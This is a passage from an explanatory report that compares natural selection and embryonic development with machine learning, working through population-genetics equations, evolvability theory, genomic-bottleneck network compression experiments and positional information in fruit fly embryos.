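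Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E[wτ]/w̄

where Var(w) is the variance of fitness, E is an average over the population, and τ is the average effect of mutation on the offspring of each type. Suppose that half the population has a fitness of 1.0 and half 1.1. Selection then raises average fitness by 0.0025/1.05, or about 0.0024. If 1% of offspring carry a new mutation and these mutations lower fitness by 0.2 on average, the second term is −0.002. Mutation cancels over four-fifths of the gain, although evolution could not continue without it.

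High mutation rates can prevent selection from preserving the best genotype. If a genome has 10,000 letters and each has a one in 10,000 chance of a copying error, only about 37% of offspring are exact copies. The best genotype then needs roughly 2.7 times the fitness of its rivals to persist. Kozyrev (2023), in *Learning by Population Genetics and Matrix Riccati Equation*, likens this breakdown to overfitting but says the idea is unproven. The resemblance is loose because overfitting means fitting the accidents of past cases, whereas this breakdown happens even in a constant environment, where there are no such accidents to fit.

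The replicator equation also assumes an infinite population. In a finite one, a new mutation starts as a single copy and can disappear by chance. *Information-Geometric Optimization with Natural Selection* (Otwinowski, LaMont and Nourmohammad, 2020) reports that, in a standard model where beneficial mutations are rare, a variant with a 1% advantage has a 99% chance of extinction. Bayes' rule has no equivalent random loss of good hypotheses. The type in the earlier example would almost certainly spread if its 1% share were 10,000 individuals in a population of a million, but not if it were one individual in a hundred. Chance can also spread traits that confer no advantage, so drift is an alternative to any explanation based on learning.

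### Lande's equation and the available variation

Body size and similar traits depend on many genes, so biologists usually follow the average trait and not the share of each genotype. Their main tool is Lande's equation, which Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, states as

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient β lists how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait when the others stay the same. G is a table of heritable variation, with each trait's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere.

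Gradient ascent, which is gradient descent used to raise a score, would change the traits in proportion to β alone. Suppose the length and depth of a bird's beak each have a heritable variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8 between them. If only length affects fitness, so that β = (1, 0), gradient ascent with a step size of 1 gives a change of (1, 0). Lande's equation gives (1, 0.8). The beak also gets deeper because many of the same genes affect both traits.

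The available variation also determines which changes happen quickly. When selection favours longer and deeper beaks equally, with β = (1, 1), the response is (1.8, 1.8). When it favours longer and shallower beaks, with β = (1, −1), the response is (0.2, −0.2), one-ninth as large, although selection is equally strong.

Some machine-learning methods reshape the gradient in a similar way. Newton's method multiplies it by a matrix that describes how sharply the score curves, and Adam, a popular training algorithm, adjusts the step for each parameter using its recent gradients. Otwinowski and colleagues show that selection on normally distributed traits follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution of traits in the population. Frank's *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law* (2025) treats natural selection and most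 learning algorithms as cases of one equation, which adds three terms: a force multiplied by a matrix, a bias, and noise. Frank also describes the equation as a notational way of dividing up change, so fitting it is no evidence that a process learns.

Frank points out that an engineer chooses the matrix or calculates it from the data, while in a population it is whatever variation happens to exist. Selection also uses up that variation. Suppose fitness falls off as a parabola on either side of a best trait value, with an initial variance and a curvature of 1 in suitable units. Without new mutations, the model of Otwinowski and colleagues gives a variance of 1/(1 + t) after time t. By t = 1, the average trait has moved halfway to the best value and half the variance is gone. By t = 9, it has moved 90% of the way and a tenth of the variance is left. The shrinking step size may help a population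 settle on a fixed optimum, but the loss of variation makes it harder to follow one that moves.

Lande's equation makes predictions that biologists can test in the field, unlike the general claim that evolution climbs gradients. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* explains that the equation assumes many genes of small effect add up to a normally distributed trait. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes that traits under selection often fail to evolve, or evolve in the opposite direction to the prediction, because they are correlated with unmeasured traits. Suppose the first of two traits has a genetic variance of 1, its covariance with the second is −0.8, and β is (1, 1.5). Selection favours an increase in the first trait, but its response is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. A biologist who measured only that trait would see the prediction fail, even though the equation may hold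 when both traits are included. A failed prediction can therefore mean that G omits a relevant trait, rather than that the learning rule is wrong.

### Small mutations and gradient descent

Neither match explains how random mutations could produce a gradient step, since DNA contains no calculation of slopes. A simple model answers this under six conditions:

- Fitness is a fixed function of the genome.
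- The genome is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length, where real DNA has four letters and can grow or shrink.
- A mutation is equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- A single parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant, and one of the two replaces it. The fitter the mutant is compared with the copy, the greater its chance.
- Organisms do not exchange DNA.

For tiny mutations, the change in fitness is proportional to how far the mutation moves the genome uphill. Suppose a genome has two numbers, fitness rises only with the first, and each mutation is equally likely to move either number up or down by a small amount ε. Selection accepts 51% of mutations that raise the first number, 49% of those that lower it, and 50% of sideways ones, which change only the second. The sideways steps cancel on average, but the accepted uphill steps slightly outnumber the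 downhill ones, so the genome moves an average of 0.005ε in the direction of the gradient per mutation tried.

After 10,000 trials, the expected gain is 50ε, but chance typically moves the first number by another 50ε in either direction. Chance is an even bigger problem in a long genome, where few mutations point in a useful direction.

The last two conditions can be replaced with more realistic ones, that the population is large and that recombination, the reshuffling of DNA between parents, fully mixes its genes. If mutations are too small to affect one another's chances of spreading, each either spreads to everyone or disappears, and the ones that spread add up to a step that is uphill in fitness on average. Relaxing the other conditions weakens the comparison more. If mutations are more common in some directions than others, the average step tilts towards those directions, and if fitness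 shifts, the target of the climb changes too.

Calling this model equivalent to stochastic gradient descent, as people sometimes do, overstates the similarity. Stochastic gradient descent is noisy because each step uses a small batch of training examples, so if every example pushes two weights up or down together, the noise also moves them together. Mutations in the model have no such link to the data. The environments each generation meets could be treated as a kind of batch, and real mutations have correlated effects, but the model would have to include both. The model's effective learning rate also depends on the steepness of the slope. Adam and similar methods vary their steps too, but engineers treat them as different algorithms from stochastic gradient descent because they train at different speeds and can reach different solutions.

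Another objection is that the result was almost inevitable. When mutations are very small and have no preferred direction, the gradient is the only direction in the model, so nearly any procedure that favours improvements will follow it on average. The model supports the claim that small mutations and steady selection tend to increase fitness, but not the idea that evolution shares the finer details of gradient descent, such as which of several equally good solutions it finds.

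### Valiant's restricted learner

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what natural selection could ever learn. He used "evolvability" in a technical sense, different from a lineage's capacity to produce useful variation. In his model, a genotype is a rule that gives a response, +1 or −1, to each condition an organism may meet. An ideal rule gives the best response. The genotype's performance is the average product of its response and the ideal one, so a genotype that responds correctly in 70% of conditions scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

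Each generation produces a limited number of mutants and tries each in a limited number of conditions. Selection keeps one that does measurably better or, if there is none, one that does about as well. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if this process gets close to any rule in the class without the population or the number of generations growing too fast as the problem gets larger. This definition is a restricted form of probably approximately correct learning, the standard theory of when examples are enough to find a good rule. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) gives the argument that anything evolvable is also learnable in this sense.

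Vitaly Feldman then characterized the restriction exactly. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states his two theorems, which show that evolvability is equivalent to learning from correlational queries. In such learning, the learner proposes a rule and finds out roughly how well it correlates with the right answers, but never sees an individual case. An evolving lineage is limited in the same way, because reproductive success does not indicate which conditions a genotype handled badly.

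A parity rule shows how much this hinders selection. Suppose the environment has 20 yes-or-no factors, each equally likely to be present or absent, and the best response depends on whether the number present from a particular subset is odd. There are 2²⁰ possible subsets, about a million. Every parity rule that uses the wrong subset scores exactly 0, even if it is wrong by only one factor, so selection has no basis for favoring one wrong rule over another. A learner that sees individual cases can treat each one as an equation and usually find the subset from a couple of dozen cases.

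Mitchell and Cheney left open how evolution assigns credit. Valiant's model gives a partial answer, in which credit goes to the whole genotype, so evolution cannot solve some problems. The theory is fairly robust to changes in its assumptions. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that the same problems remain evolvable when the ideal rule changes slowly. However, Feldman's theorem turns a learning algorithm into an evolving population by using mutations designed to suit that algorithm. Real mutations are not designed, so the theorem shows what evolution could achieve with the right mutations but does not predict what any real lineage will achieve.

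### Sex and multiplicative weights

IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) notes that computer scientists and statisticians have repeatedly rediscovered an algorithm called multiplicative weight updates. To choose among options, the algorithm gives each one a weight, multiplies each weight by 1 + η × payoff, and rescales the weights to add up to one. η sets how strongly the algorithm reacts to payoffs. *Making the most of potential* shows that the formula becomes the replicator equation as η grows without limit.

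Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, found the multiplicative weights algorithm in the equations for sexual populations. Each gene is a player in a game, its options are its alleles (the different versions of the gene), and all players receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness. Suppose that organisms with both allele A of one gene and allele B of another have a fitness of 1.02 and all others 1.00. If 30% of the population carry B, carriers of A have an average fitness of 1 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 1.006. If A starts at 50%, it rises to about 50.15% in one generation. Multiplicative weights with a learning rate η of 0.02 and a payoff of 0.3 for A gives the same figure.

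The original result required weak selection, meaning small differences in fitness, and required the share of each combination of alleles to be the product of the separate shares, as it is when genes mix freely. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, showed that the result holds for the shares of individual alleles without either requirement. This makes the result more general but hardly helps to explain sex. Without mutation, an allele's share changes in proportion to the average fitness of its carriers whether a species has sex or not, although sex changes which other alleles those carriers have. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014), Christos Papadimitriou, who worked on the original result, believed that part of the role of sex is to carry out the algorithm, but had not proved it.

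Another dispute concerns diversity. Chastain and colleagues note that the algorithm balances total past payoff against entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, and suggest that this may help explain why populations stay diverse. But past payoffs keep adding up, while the entropy of two alleles can never exceed 1 bit. If both alleles start at 50% and one has a steady 1% advantage, its share exceeds 99% after 500 generations, and the entropy has fallen to about 0.06 bits. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (2014) uses the same algorithm to draw the opposite conclusion from Chastain and colleagues. *Game changing mutation* adds that they did not show that the process settles down or that fitness always rises.

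Recombination can lower a population's average fitness. Suppose half of a population carries A with B and the other half carries a with b. Both combinations have a fitness of 1, while the mixed pairs have a fitness of 0.5. After one round of random mating with free recombination, a quarter of the offspring have a mixed pair, and average fitness drops from 1 to 0.875. Multiplicative weights still describes the change in each allele's share, even though average fitness has fallen.

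### Fitness without a fixed target

Even with no mutation or sex, average fitness can fall when an organism's success depends on what the others do. For example, a prey species may have a new colour that predators overlook while it is rare. If the new colour's fitness is 1.1 − 0.2p, where p is its share of the population, and the old colour's is 1, the new colour spreads from a few individuals until p approaches one half, where the two are equally fit. Average fitness rises from about 1 to 1.0125 when p reaches one quarter, then falls back towards 1. The replicator equation holds throughout, but average fitness does not keep improving as a training loss is meant to. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that kept its advantage would approach certainty, whereas the new colour loses its advantage as it spreads.

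Changing surroundings are less of a problem if they change regularly. In *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments*, by Omer, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2025), simulated microbes grow on one nutrient until it runs out, then switch to another. A microbe that devotes more of its protein to the present nutrient grows faster now but takes longer to adjust after the switch. The microbes evolve the division of protein that uses up the resources soonest, counting the delay. In the simplest version, if the maximum growth rate is 1 per hour, the time scale of adjustment is one hour and the population grows a hundredfold between switches, the evolved growth rate is 82% of the maximum.

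When some nutrients tend to follow others, the evolved proteins come to reflect the probability of each switch, much as the plant divides its seeds between wet and dry years and a model fits the statistics of its training data. This requires the switching probabilities to stay the same for long enough. "Growth rate" would have been the wrong entry in the loss-function row, because the microbes evolved to grow more slowly than they could have.

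Evolution can also change its own learning procedure, whereas gradient descent normally keeps the same formula while the weights change during training. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) emphasise in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that variation, selection and inheritance are all products of evolution. A change in how limbs develop alters which limb shapes later mutations can produce. A species can alter its surroundings and so change which of its traits selection favours. The ancestors of animal cells reproduced on their own, but animal cells now reproduce only as parts of a body. Whether such changes tend to make later adaptation easier is disputed, and researchers can study the question by simulating the evolution of gene networks.

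### Evolution as the source of a starting point

All these comparisons put evolution in the place of training. We could instead compare training to an animal's lifetime of learning, and evolution to whatever sets up the network beforehand. The digit network began with random weights, whereas evolution has already shaped an animal's brain by the time it is born. On this view, the genome supplies something closer to the starting weights and the settings of the learning procedure than to the finished weights.

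*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) simulates a population of neural networks that both evolve and learn. Each network inherits its starting weights, trains on a task by gradient descent and is then assigned a fitness based on its performance. The three fittest networks become parents, but their offspring inherit the parents' weights from before training, with small random changes, so nothing learned is passed on. Because fitness is measured after training, selection can favour networks that learn well, whether or not they perform well at the start.

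One task was to learn facts about living things, for example that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks had not improved at the task before training, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that started from random weights. On a second task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks kept it up for about five time steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than untrained ones. But their choices of left or right matched those of successful networks more often than expected by chance. Biologists call the idea that learning ability can steer evolution in this way the Baldwin effect.

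The journal *eLife* judged the evidence incomplete, and one reviewer asked for a null model that repeats brief training and random changes without selection, to see how much of the faster learning came from selection. Another reviewer pointed out that earlier work had evolved starting weights in much the same way, including a well-known 1987 simulation by Hinton and Nowlan. That reviewer also suspected that the evolved networks had learned to represent all the items as very different from one another, which would make the task easier to learn but hide the natural groupings among the items.

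The networks also evolved on the same task that they later learned, so the speed-up is not evidence that they learn better in general. Showing that would require evolving networks on many tasks and then testing them on a new one, as the first reviewer suggested. The same reviewer doubted that the simulated inheritance was realistic, because each offspring receives every weight of its parent's network to some precision, whereas an animal inherits DNA, which may not have room to list all its brain's connections.

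## Measuring compression: the genome and the brain's wiring

One reason to call the genome a compressed description of the brain is that it contains far fewer bits than a list of the brain's connections would. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the human genome contains about 10⁹ bits. A list of the connections in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take at least 10¹⁵ bits.

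One of them, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, had earlier named this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) calculated it for the whole brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each. Identifying one of 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ connections takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome's capacity is closer to 6 × 10⁹ bits than to 10⁹, but the list would still be about 600,000 times too long, even if DNA did nothing except wire the brain.

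Small animals don't face this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table marking each possible connection as present or absent needs 302² bits, or about 90,000. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain also have largely the same wiring, so a complete list in the DNA is at least possible.

In a large brain, DNA therefore cannot list most connections one by one, but the count doesn't measure how much of the wiring the genome determines. It treats every conceivable wiring as equally possible, whereas growing neurons can reach only some targets. For this reason, *Constructive connectomics* argues that its figure of about 10 terabytes for a naive list of a mouse's connections overestimates the information needed.

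*Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work on program length to argue that a brain can't be more complex than the instructions that build it, so a full list of its connections must be hugely redundant. That holds for a program that runs without outside input. But if the rule is "connect to a random tenth of your neighbours", a list of the resulting connections may need an enormous number of bits, all supplied by chance, even though the rule is only a few words long. Experience adds more information. Chaitin's limit therefore applies only to the part of the wiring that the inherited instructions fix.

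Some behavior is clearly inherited. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different length and complexity. Young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

### Three measures of the information in a genome

These counts measure storage capacity, at two bits per letter of DNA. The share of that capacity that affects the body can range from almost none to all of it in a given genome.

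A second measure is the information that selection keeps up. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define it by comparing how evolution would turn out with selection and without it:

D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ)

The sum runs over the possible sequences, φ is the probability of each one without selection, and ψ is its probability with selection. If selection fixes one letter out of four equally likely ones, D is 2 bits. If a site has two equally likely variants and selection raises the better one's probability to 90%, D is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits.

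Small contributions from many sites add up. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population with 1,000 such sites under weak selection. Each site held about 0.09 bits, meaning that the better variant appeared about two times in three instead of one in two. Together the sites held 88 bits, which a count of only the letters under strong selection would have missed.

*Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports on a comparison of 240 mammal species, which found that at least 11.6% of the human genome, or 332 million letters, has changed less than it would have without selection. If selection fixed every one of those letters, they would hold 664 million bits, about a ninth of the genome's capacity, which is a rough starting figure. Hledík and colleagues expect less than 2 bits per letter in such regions, because several sequences can often do the same job, but they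 also think the remaining DNA could hold a considerable amount in total through many weakly selected sites. Nobody yet knows the true figure for any real organism, and it would include information for building the liver and skeleton as well as the brain.

The third measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* explains that no algorithm can compute this length in general, and that the definition puts no limit on how long the program may run. An embryo, by contrast, has limited time to develop. A researcher can show that a short program exists by writing one, but usually can't show that it is the shortest.

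The three measures can give very different values for the same DNA. Suppose that selection requires a stretch of a million letters to be all A. The stretch has a capacity of 2 million bits and holds 2 million bits of selected information, but its shortest description is a program of a few words. A million random letters that selection ignores have the same capacity and a shortest description of close to 2 million bits, but they hold no selected information.

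Zador suggests that the small genome acts as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages overfitting, because only fairly general wiring rules can fit into it. He argues that the genome did not have to be this small, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as large. This reasoning depends on measuring the genome by its capacity. But if only about a ninth of human DNA shows the effects of selection, the genome may have plenty of unused space, and something other than the number of letters may limit how much wiring it can specify.

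### A short rule with nothing compressed

Simple rules can produce very large networks. In Zador's example, the single rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid. In a grid of a million neurons, identifying one neuron takes about 20 bits, so listing every neuron's four targets takes about 80 million bits. The rule is 39 characters long, or 312 bits at 8 bits per character.

The grid's 312-bit description did not come from compressing the list, which never had to exist. An autoencoder, by contrast, starts with a picture and compresses it.

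A genome far smaller than the brain's wiring list could likewise have arisen in two ways. Something could have summarised a finished wiring diagram and stored the summary in DNA. Or, without any diagram to start from, mutations could have changed the wiring rules and selection kept the changes that led to more offspring. Ordinary evolution resembles the second because it has no step that takes in a body and writes out a genome, which also weakened the comparison with an autoencoder.

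Researchers can compress a wiring diagram by grouping its neurons into types. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* sorts 131,811 neurons of the fruit fly's brain into 8,453 types. A table of which types connect has about 240 times fewer entries than a table of which neurons connect, but it omits the details of individual cells. This is good evidence that the fly's wiring is regular, as it would be if short rules produced it. It doesn't show how the fly's genome came to have those rules.

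### A small network that writes a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues built an artificial system in which the wiring diagram does come first. A large "p-network" (for phenotype) does the task, and a much smaller "g-network" (for genome) generates the p-network's weights.

For handwritten digits, the large network has 784 inputs, 800 hidden units and 10 outputs, with 636,010 parameters. Every unit has a label of ten binary digits. For an input pixel, five digits give the horizontal position and five the vertical one, while a hidden unit's label is just a number. A small network takes the labels of two units, 20 digits in total, and returns the weight of the connection between them. Running it once for every pair of units in two adjacent layers gives all the weights between those layers. The system uses one small network for each of the two layers of weights and a third for the hidden units'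 biases. When the small networks have 30 units in their first hidden layer, they and the ten uncompressed output biases have 1,973 parameters in total, 322 times fewer than the large network.

The goal is to minimise

J = E + γH

E is the large network's error on the task before it has had any training of its own. H is the information content of the artificial genome, for which the number of parameters serves as a substitute, and γ sets how much error is worth accepting for a smaller genome. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues chose a size for the small networks, which fixes H, and then reduced E as far as they could. They did this by alternating between the two:

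1. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly, on 10,000 digit images.
2. Train the small networks to predict the resulting weights from the labels.
3. Replace all the large network's compressed weights with the small networks' predictions.
4. Go back to training the large network, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

After the last cycle, the large network is tested on images not used in training, with only the weights that the small networks generated. Shuvaev and colleagues also applied the method to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes, using a large network with nine layers and about 1.4 million parameters.

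| Task | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of the ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

An untrained network with random weights scores 10% on either task. Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights that the small networks had generated for the digit task, and accuracy fell to 10%. The ability to read digits therefore depends on the arrangement of the weights and not just on their spread of values. But when trained, the shuffled network learned much faster than an ordinary one. Any study claiming that an artificial genome speeds up learning should include this control, because weights of suitable sizes can help even in the wrong places.

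The method also worked on video games, where a network learns from its score. In BeamRider, a shooting game, a network compressed 492-fold played almost as well in its first game as the ordinary network did after training. Performance stayed high up to about 3,500-fold compression.

This experiment involves compression in the strict sense, because training produces a set of weights and the small networks then store a shorter, imperfect version of it. This step also departs from evolution, because the weights learned in one generation shape the next genome, as if a pianist's practice changed the DNA their children inherit. Gradient descent trains both the large network, which stands for an animal's lifetime of learning, and the small ones, which stand for evolution. Shuvaev and colleagues call the step Lamarckian, after the theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired, and accept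 that it is biologically unrealistic. They argue that the net effect is still similar to Darwinian evolution, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Other simulations are closer to evolution in some respects. Midler and Vazquez prevented learned changes from being inherited, but the offspring received every weight, so there was no bottleneck. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that used an evolutionary search to set the connection probabilities between neuron types. The resulting networks had some innate abilities, including control of movement. Because this method keeps a compact code and doesn't use a gradient, it is better evidence that selection could find such codes.

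### Where compression did not help

Shuvaev and colleagues expected the bottleneck to extract general features of images, which would help on related tasks. They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits. A network that started with weights from the small networks trained on digits took somewhat longer to learn to recognise clothing than one that started with random weights. The researchers suggest that the code had overfitted to digits, and that both tasks may be too simple to require general features.

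On the colour photographs, the compressed networks started far ahead but did not learn any faster. When Shuvaev and colleagues shifted each learning curve, it coincided with that of an ordinary network. The small networks had given the large one only a head start, equivalent to some training.

They then moved from the photographs to pictures of house numbers. An ordinary network needed about 20 passes through the new data. A network that started with the full, uncompressed weights from the photograph task needed about one, and the compressed version did equally well with 92 times fewer stored numbers. So the large speed-up came from training on the photographs first, and compression preserved it without increasing it.

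Compression helped only when a few layers were transferred and the rest started at random. When only the first layer was transferred, a network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes if the small network had generated that layer, and after 4.8 if it was copied directly from the trained network. Compression also sped up learning when the first two layers were transferred, but with the last two it did worse than a random start. Early layers of image networks tend to respond to edges and simple patterns, which photographs and house numbers share, while the last layers separate categories such as cats and aeroplanes.

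The best result for generalisation came from HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. Uncompressed controllers often earned high scores with tricks, such as making the animal slide along on its back. Controllers compressed only 4.9-fold made it run normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much faster, apparently because the others' tricks no longer worked.

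The theorem that ties short rules to low error helps explain this mixture. At 32 bits per parameter, the 322-fold compressed digit network takes about 63,000 bits. If it had matched all 60,000 training labels, the theorem would have guaranteed an error rate below 73% on new digits, with 99% confidence. For the uncompressed network, the formula gives an upper limit of 235, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Compression therefore improves the guarantee for new digits, but the guarantee doesn't cover clothes, which come from a different source.

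Even within a single task, compression does not reliably predict accuracy on new data. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) estimated how many bits the hidden layers of trained networks kept about their inputs, which measures compression of a network's states, not its weights. The correlation between this estimate and accuracy on held-out data was strongly positive for some combinations of network design and dataset and strongly negative for others.

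Testing whether a compact code generalises therefore takes two separate measurements. One is the size of the code at a given level of performance. The other is performance on a task that played no part in producing the code, compared with that of an uncompressed system with the same training. Zador's evidence from the brain does not yet include the second. He notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, as one would expect if the genome held a general rule. But similar wiring could also result from shared developmental origins, whether or not the rule works on new tasks.

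### How much a compression ratio proves

A compression ratio such as 322-fold depends on the size of the original network. The digit network at the start of this report scored about 95% with 23,860 parameters, only about 12 times the 1,973 parameters of Shuvaev and colleagues.

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, offer a null model for compression. They took a digit network with 199,210 parameters, gave it random starting weights θ₀ and set

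θ = θ₀ + Pz

where z is a short list of numbers and P is a fixed random table that turns changes in z into changes in all the weights θ. Gradient descent could adjust only z. With 750 numbers in z, the network reached 90% of the accuracy of the fully trained one. To store it, one needs only those 750 numbers and the two seeds from which a computer can regenerate θ₀ and P, which is about 260 times less than the full set of weights. Nothing in this code resembles a genome, wiring rules or development.

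Li and colleagues also varied the size of the network. The largest network had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the length of z that each needed differed by a factor of only 1.33. The largest network's compression ratio was therefore about 18 times higher, even though its underlying solution was no simpler.

The length of z is still informative. When Li and colleagues gave the training images random labels, so that the network could only memorise them, it needed about 190,000 numbers, nearly four per image. A solution that fits in 750 numbers must be using real regularities in the digits. But given the null model, we cannot infer a genome-like mechanism from a high compression ratio.

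Random codes also match a model with more biology in it. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, give each neuron a level of activity for each of a few genes. A small table then sets how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection, and the weight between two neurons is

wᵢⱼ = Σ xᵢₐ Oₐᵦ xⱼᵦ

where xᵢₐ is the activity of gene a in neuron i, Oₐᵦ is the table's entry for genes a and b, and the sum runs over all pairs of genes. In one version, each gene's activity falls off with distance from a centre, as many chemical signals do in an embryo, so a gene needs only three numbers per layer. This version scored above 80% on digits with about 4,000-fold compression. But in networks with a hidden layer, a code built from random patterns did about as well. The gene-based code beat the random one only in a network without a hidden layer, and only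 at the smallest code sizes.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on memory. Its networks read a string of binary digits and had to report, for example, whether the sum of the last n digits was odd or even. The networks grew by adding a copy of the same module for each longer n. Each new module of 80 neurons added 6,400 weights when backpropagation set the links between modules directly, but the number of trained parameters hardly rose when a small network generated the links. Networks with fewer than 60 neurons per module also withstood random changes to these links better if the small network had generated them.

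Hamidi and colleagues found that the links themselves were highly regular, and could rebuild them to 90% fidelity from at most 7 of a possible 80 patterns. They point out that some regularity across modules is to be expected, because the small network calculates the links as a continuous function of the module's position. That regularity is therefore more a result of the method than a finding about the task. They trained both networks by backpropagation and leave to future work whether the bottleneck leads the large network to learn reusable structure.

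These ratios also omit what it takes to label the neurons. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that their labels grow very slowly with the size of the network, so 34 binary digits are enough to give each of 10¹⁰ neurons its own. A programmer can easily number the units of an artificial network, but each cell in an embryo has to acquire its identity from its ancestry and its surroundings. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that the family tree of dividing cells helps provide this identity. Related cells stay near one another and have similar gene activity, which creates gradients that growing nerve fibres can follow. Any such signal is chemical and therefore noisy, so the precision of the wiring depends on how accurately a cell can read it as well as on how much the genome can store.

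## Measuring compression: how fly embryo cells read their position

In the early fruit fly embryo, biologists have measured how much information a cell's chemistry carries about its position despite the noise. The comparison with machine learning rests on these measurements and on a prediction that researchers checked in mutants. "Reading" means only that the levels of certain proteins in a cell affect what the cell does next.

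### Four proteins that vary along the embryo

Three hours after a fly lays an egg, the embryo is a nearly featureless layer of about 16,000 cells (strictly, nuclei, because the membranes between them are still forming). Yet some proteins already form stripes that match the future segments of the maggot. *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (Bialek, 2024) traces the stripes back through three layers of molecules. The mother supplies three signals, one concentrated at the head end of the egg, one at the tail end and one at both ends. These signals control four gap genes, called hunchback, Krüppel, giant and knirps, which also regulate one another. They are named gap genes because a mutation in one of them leaves a large gap in the body plan. Their proteins control eight pair-rule genes, whose proteins form the stripes.

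Each gap protein forms broad bands with sloping edges, so its level narrows down where a cell can be. For one gene, the error in locating a cell is roughly

σₓ = σ_g / |slope|

where σ_g is how much the level varies between embryos at the same place, and the slope is how fast the average level changes along the embryo. Suppose that the level, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by 0.1 over 1% of the embryo's length and varies by 0.1 between embryos. The error is then 1% of the length. Where the level peaks, the slope is zero and that gene alone cannot locate the cell, but another gap gene usually has a slope there. If the noise in two genes is independent and each gives an error of 1.4%, the two together give about 1%.

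Dubuis, Tkačik and colleagues (2013), in *Positional information, in bits*, stained 24 embryos with fluorescent antibodies against all four gap proteins. They studied the middle 80% of the embryo, from head to tail. No single protein's level indicated position well everywhere in this region, but the four levels together indicated it throughout with an error close to 1% of the embryo's length. The stripes and a fold that later forms behind the head also vary in position by about 1% between embryos, so the gap proteins specify position about as precisely as the embryo places these features.

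### Positional information in bits

Tkačik, Dubuis and colleagues (2014), in *Positional information, positional error, and read-out precision in morphogenesis*, define positional information as the mutual information between the protein levels g and the position x:

I(g;x) = Σ P(g,x) log₂ [P(g,x) / (P(g)P(x))]

The sum runs over all combinations of level and position. P(g,x) is how often a combination occurs, and P(g) and P(x) are how often its level and its position occur overall. Suppose a gene is on in the front half of the embryo and off in the back half. The two combinations that occur have a probability of ½ each and contribute ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ bit each, for a total of 1 bit. A second gene that is on only in the middle half would divide the embryo into four equal zones, and the two genes together would carry 2 bits.

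For an error that follows a bell curve, there is a short cut. A bell curve with spread σ leaves as much uncertainty as an even spread over a stretch √(2πe) × σ wide, or about 4.13σ. With an error of 1%, knowing the protein levels is therefore like narrowing a cell's location to a stretch of 4.13% of the embryo. The information gained is

I = log₂(1 / (0.01 × 4.13)) = log₂ 24.2 ≈ 4.6 bits

Dubuis and colleagues obtained 4.57 ± 0.02 bits by applying this formula to the measured errors, and 4.97 ± 0.23 bits directly from the distribution of protein levels. Tkačik and colleagues later found 4.3 ± 0.07 bits across four sets of embryos, counting only the middle 80% of the embryo. The formula gives about the same value for that stretch, since log₂(0.8 / 0.0413) is about 4.3. Because positional information depends on the stretch of the embryo measured, that stretch should be reported with the figure.

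These figures are not quite enough to identify every cell by its position. The middle 80% of the embryo contains about 58 cells in a row, and telling them apart takes log₂ 58, or about 5.9 bits. The cells lie about 1.4% of the embryo's length apart, so with an error of 1%, about half of all estimates would fall closer to a neighbour's position than to the cell's own.

### What on/off reading loses

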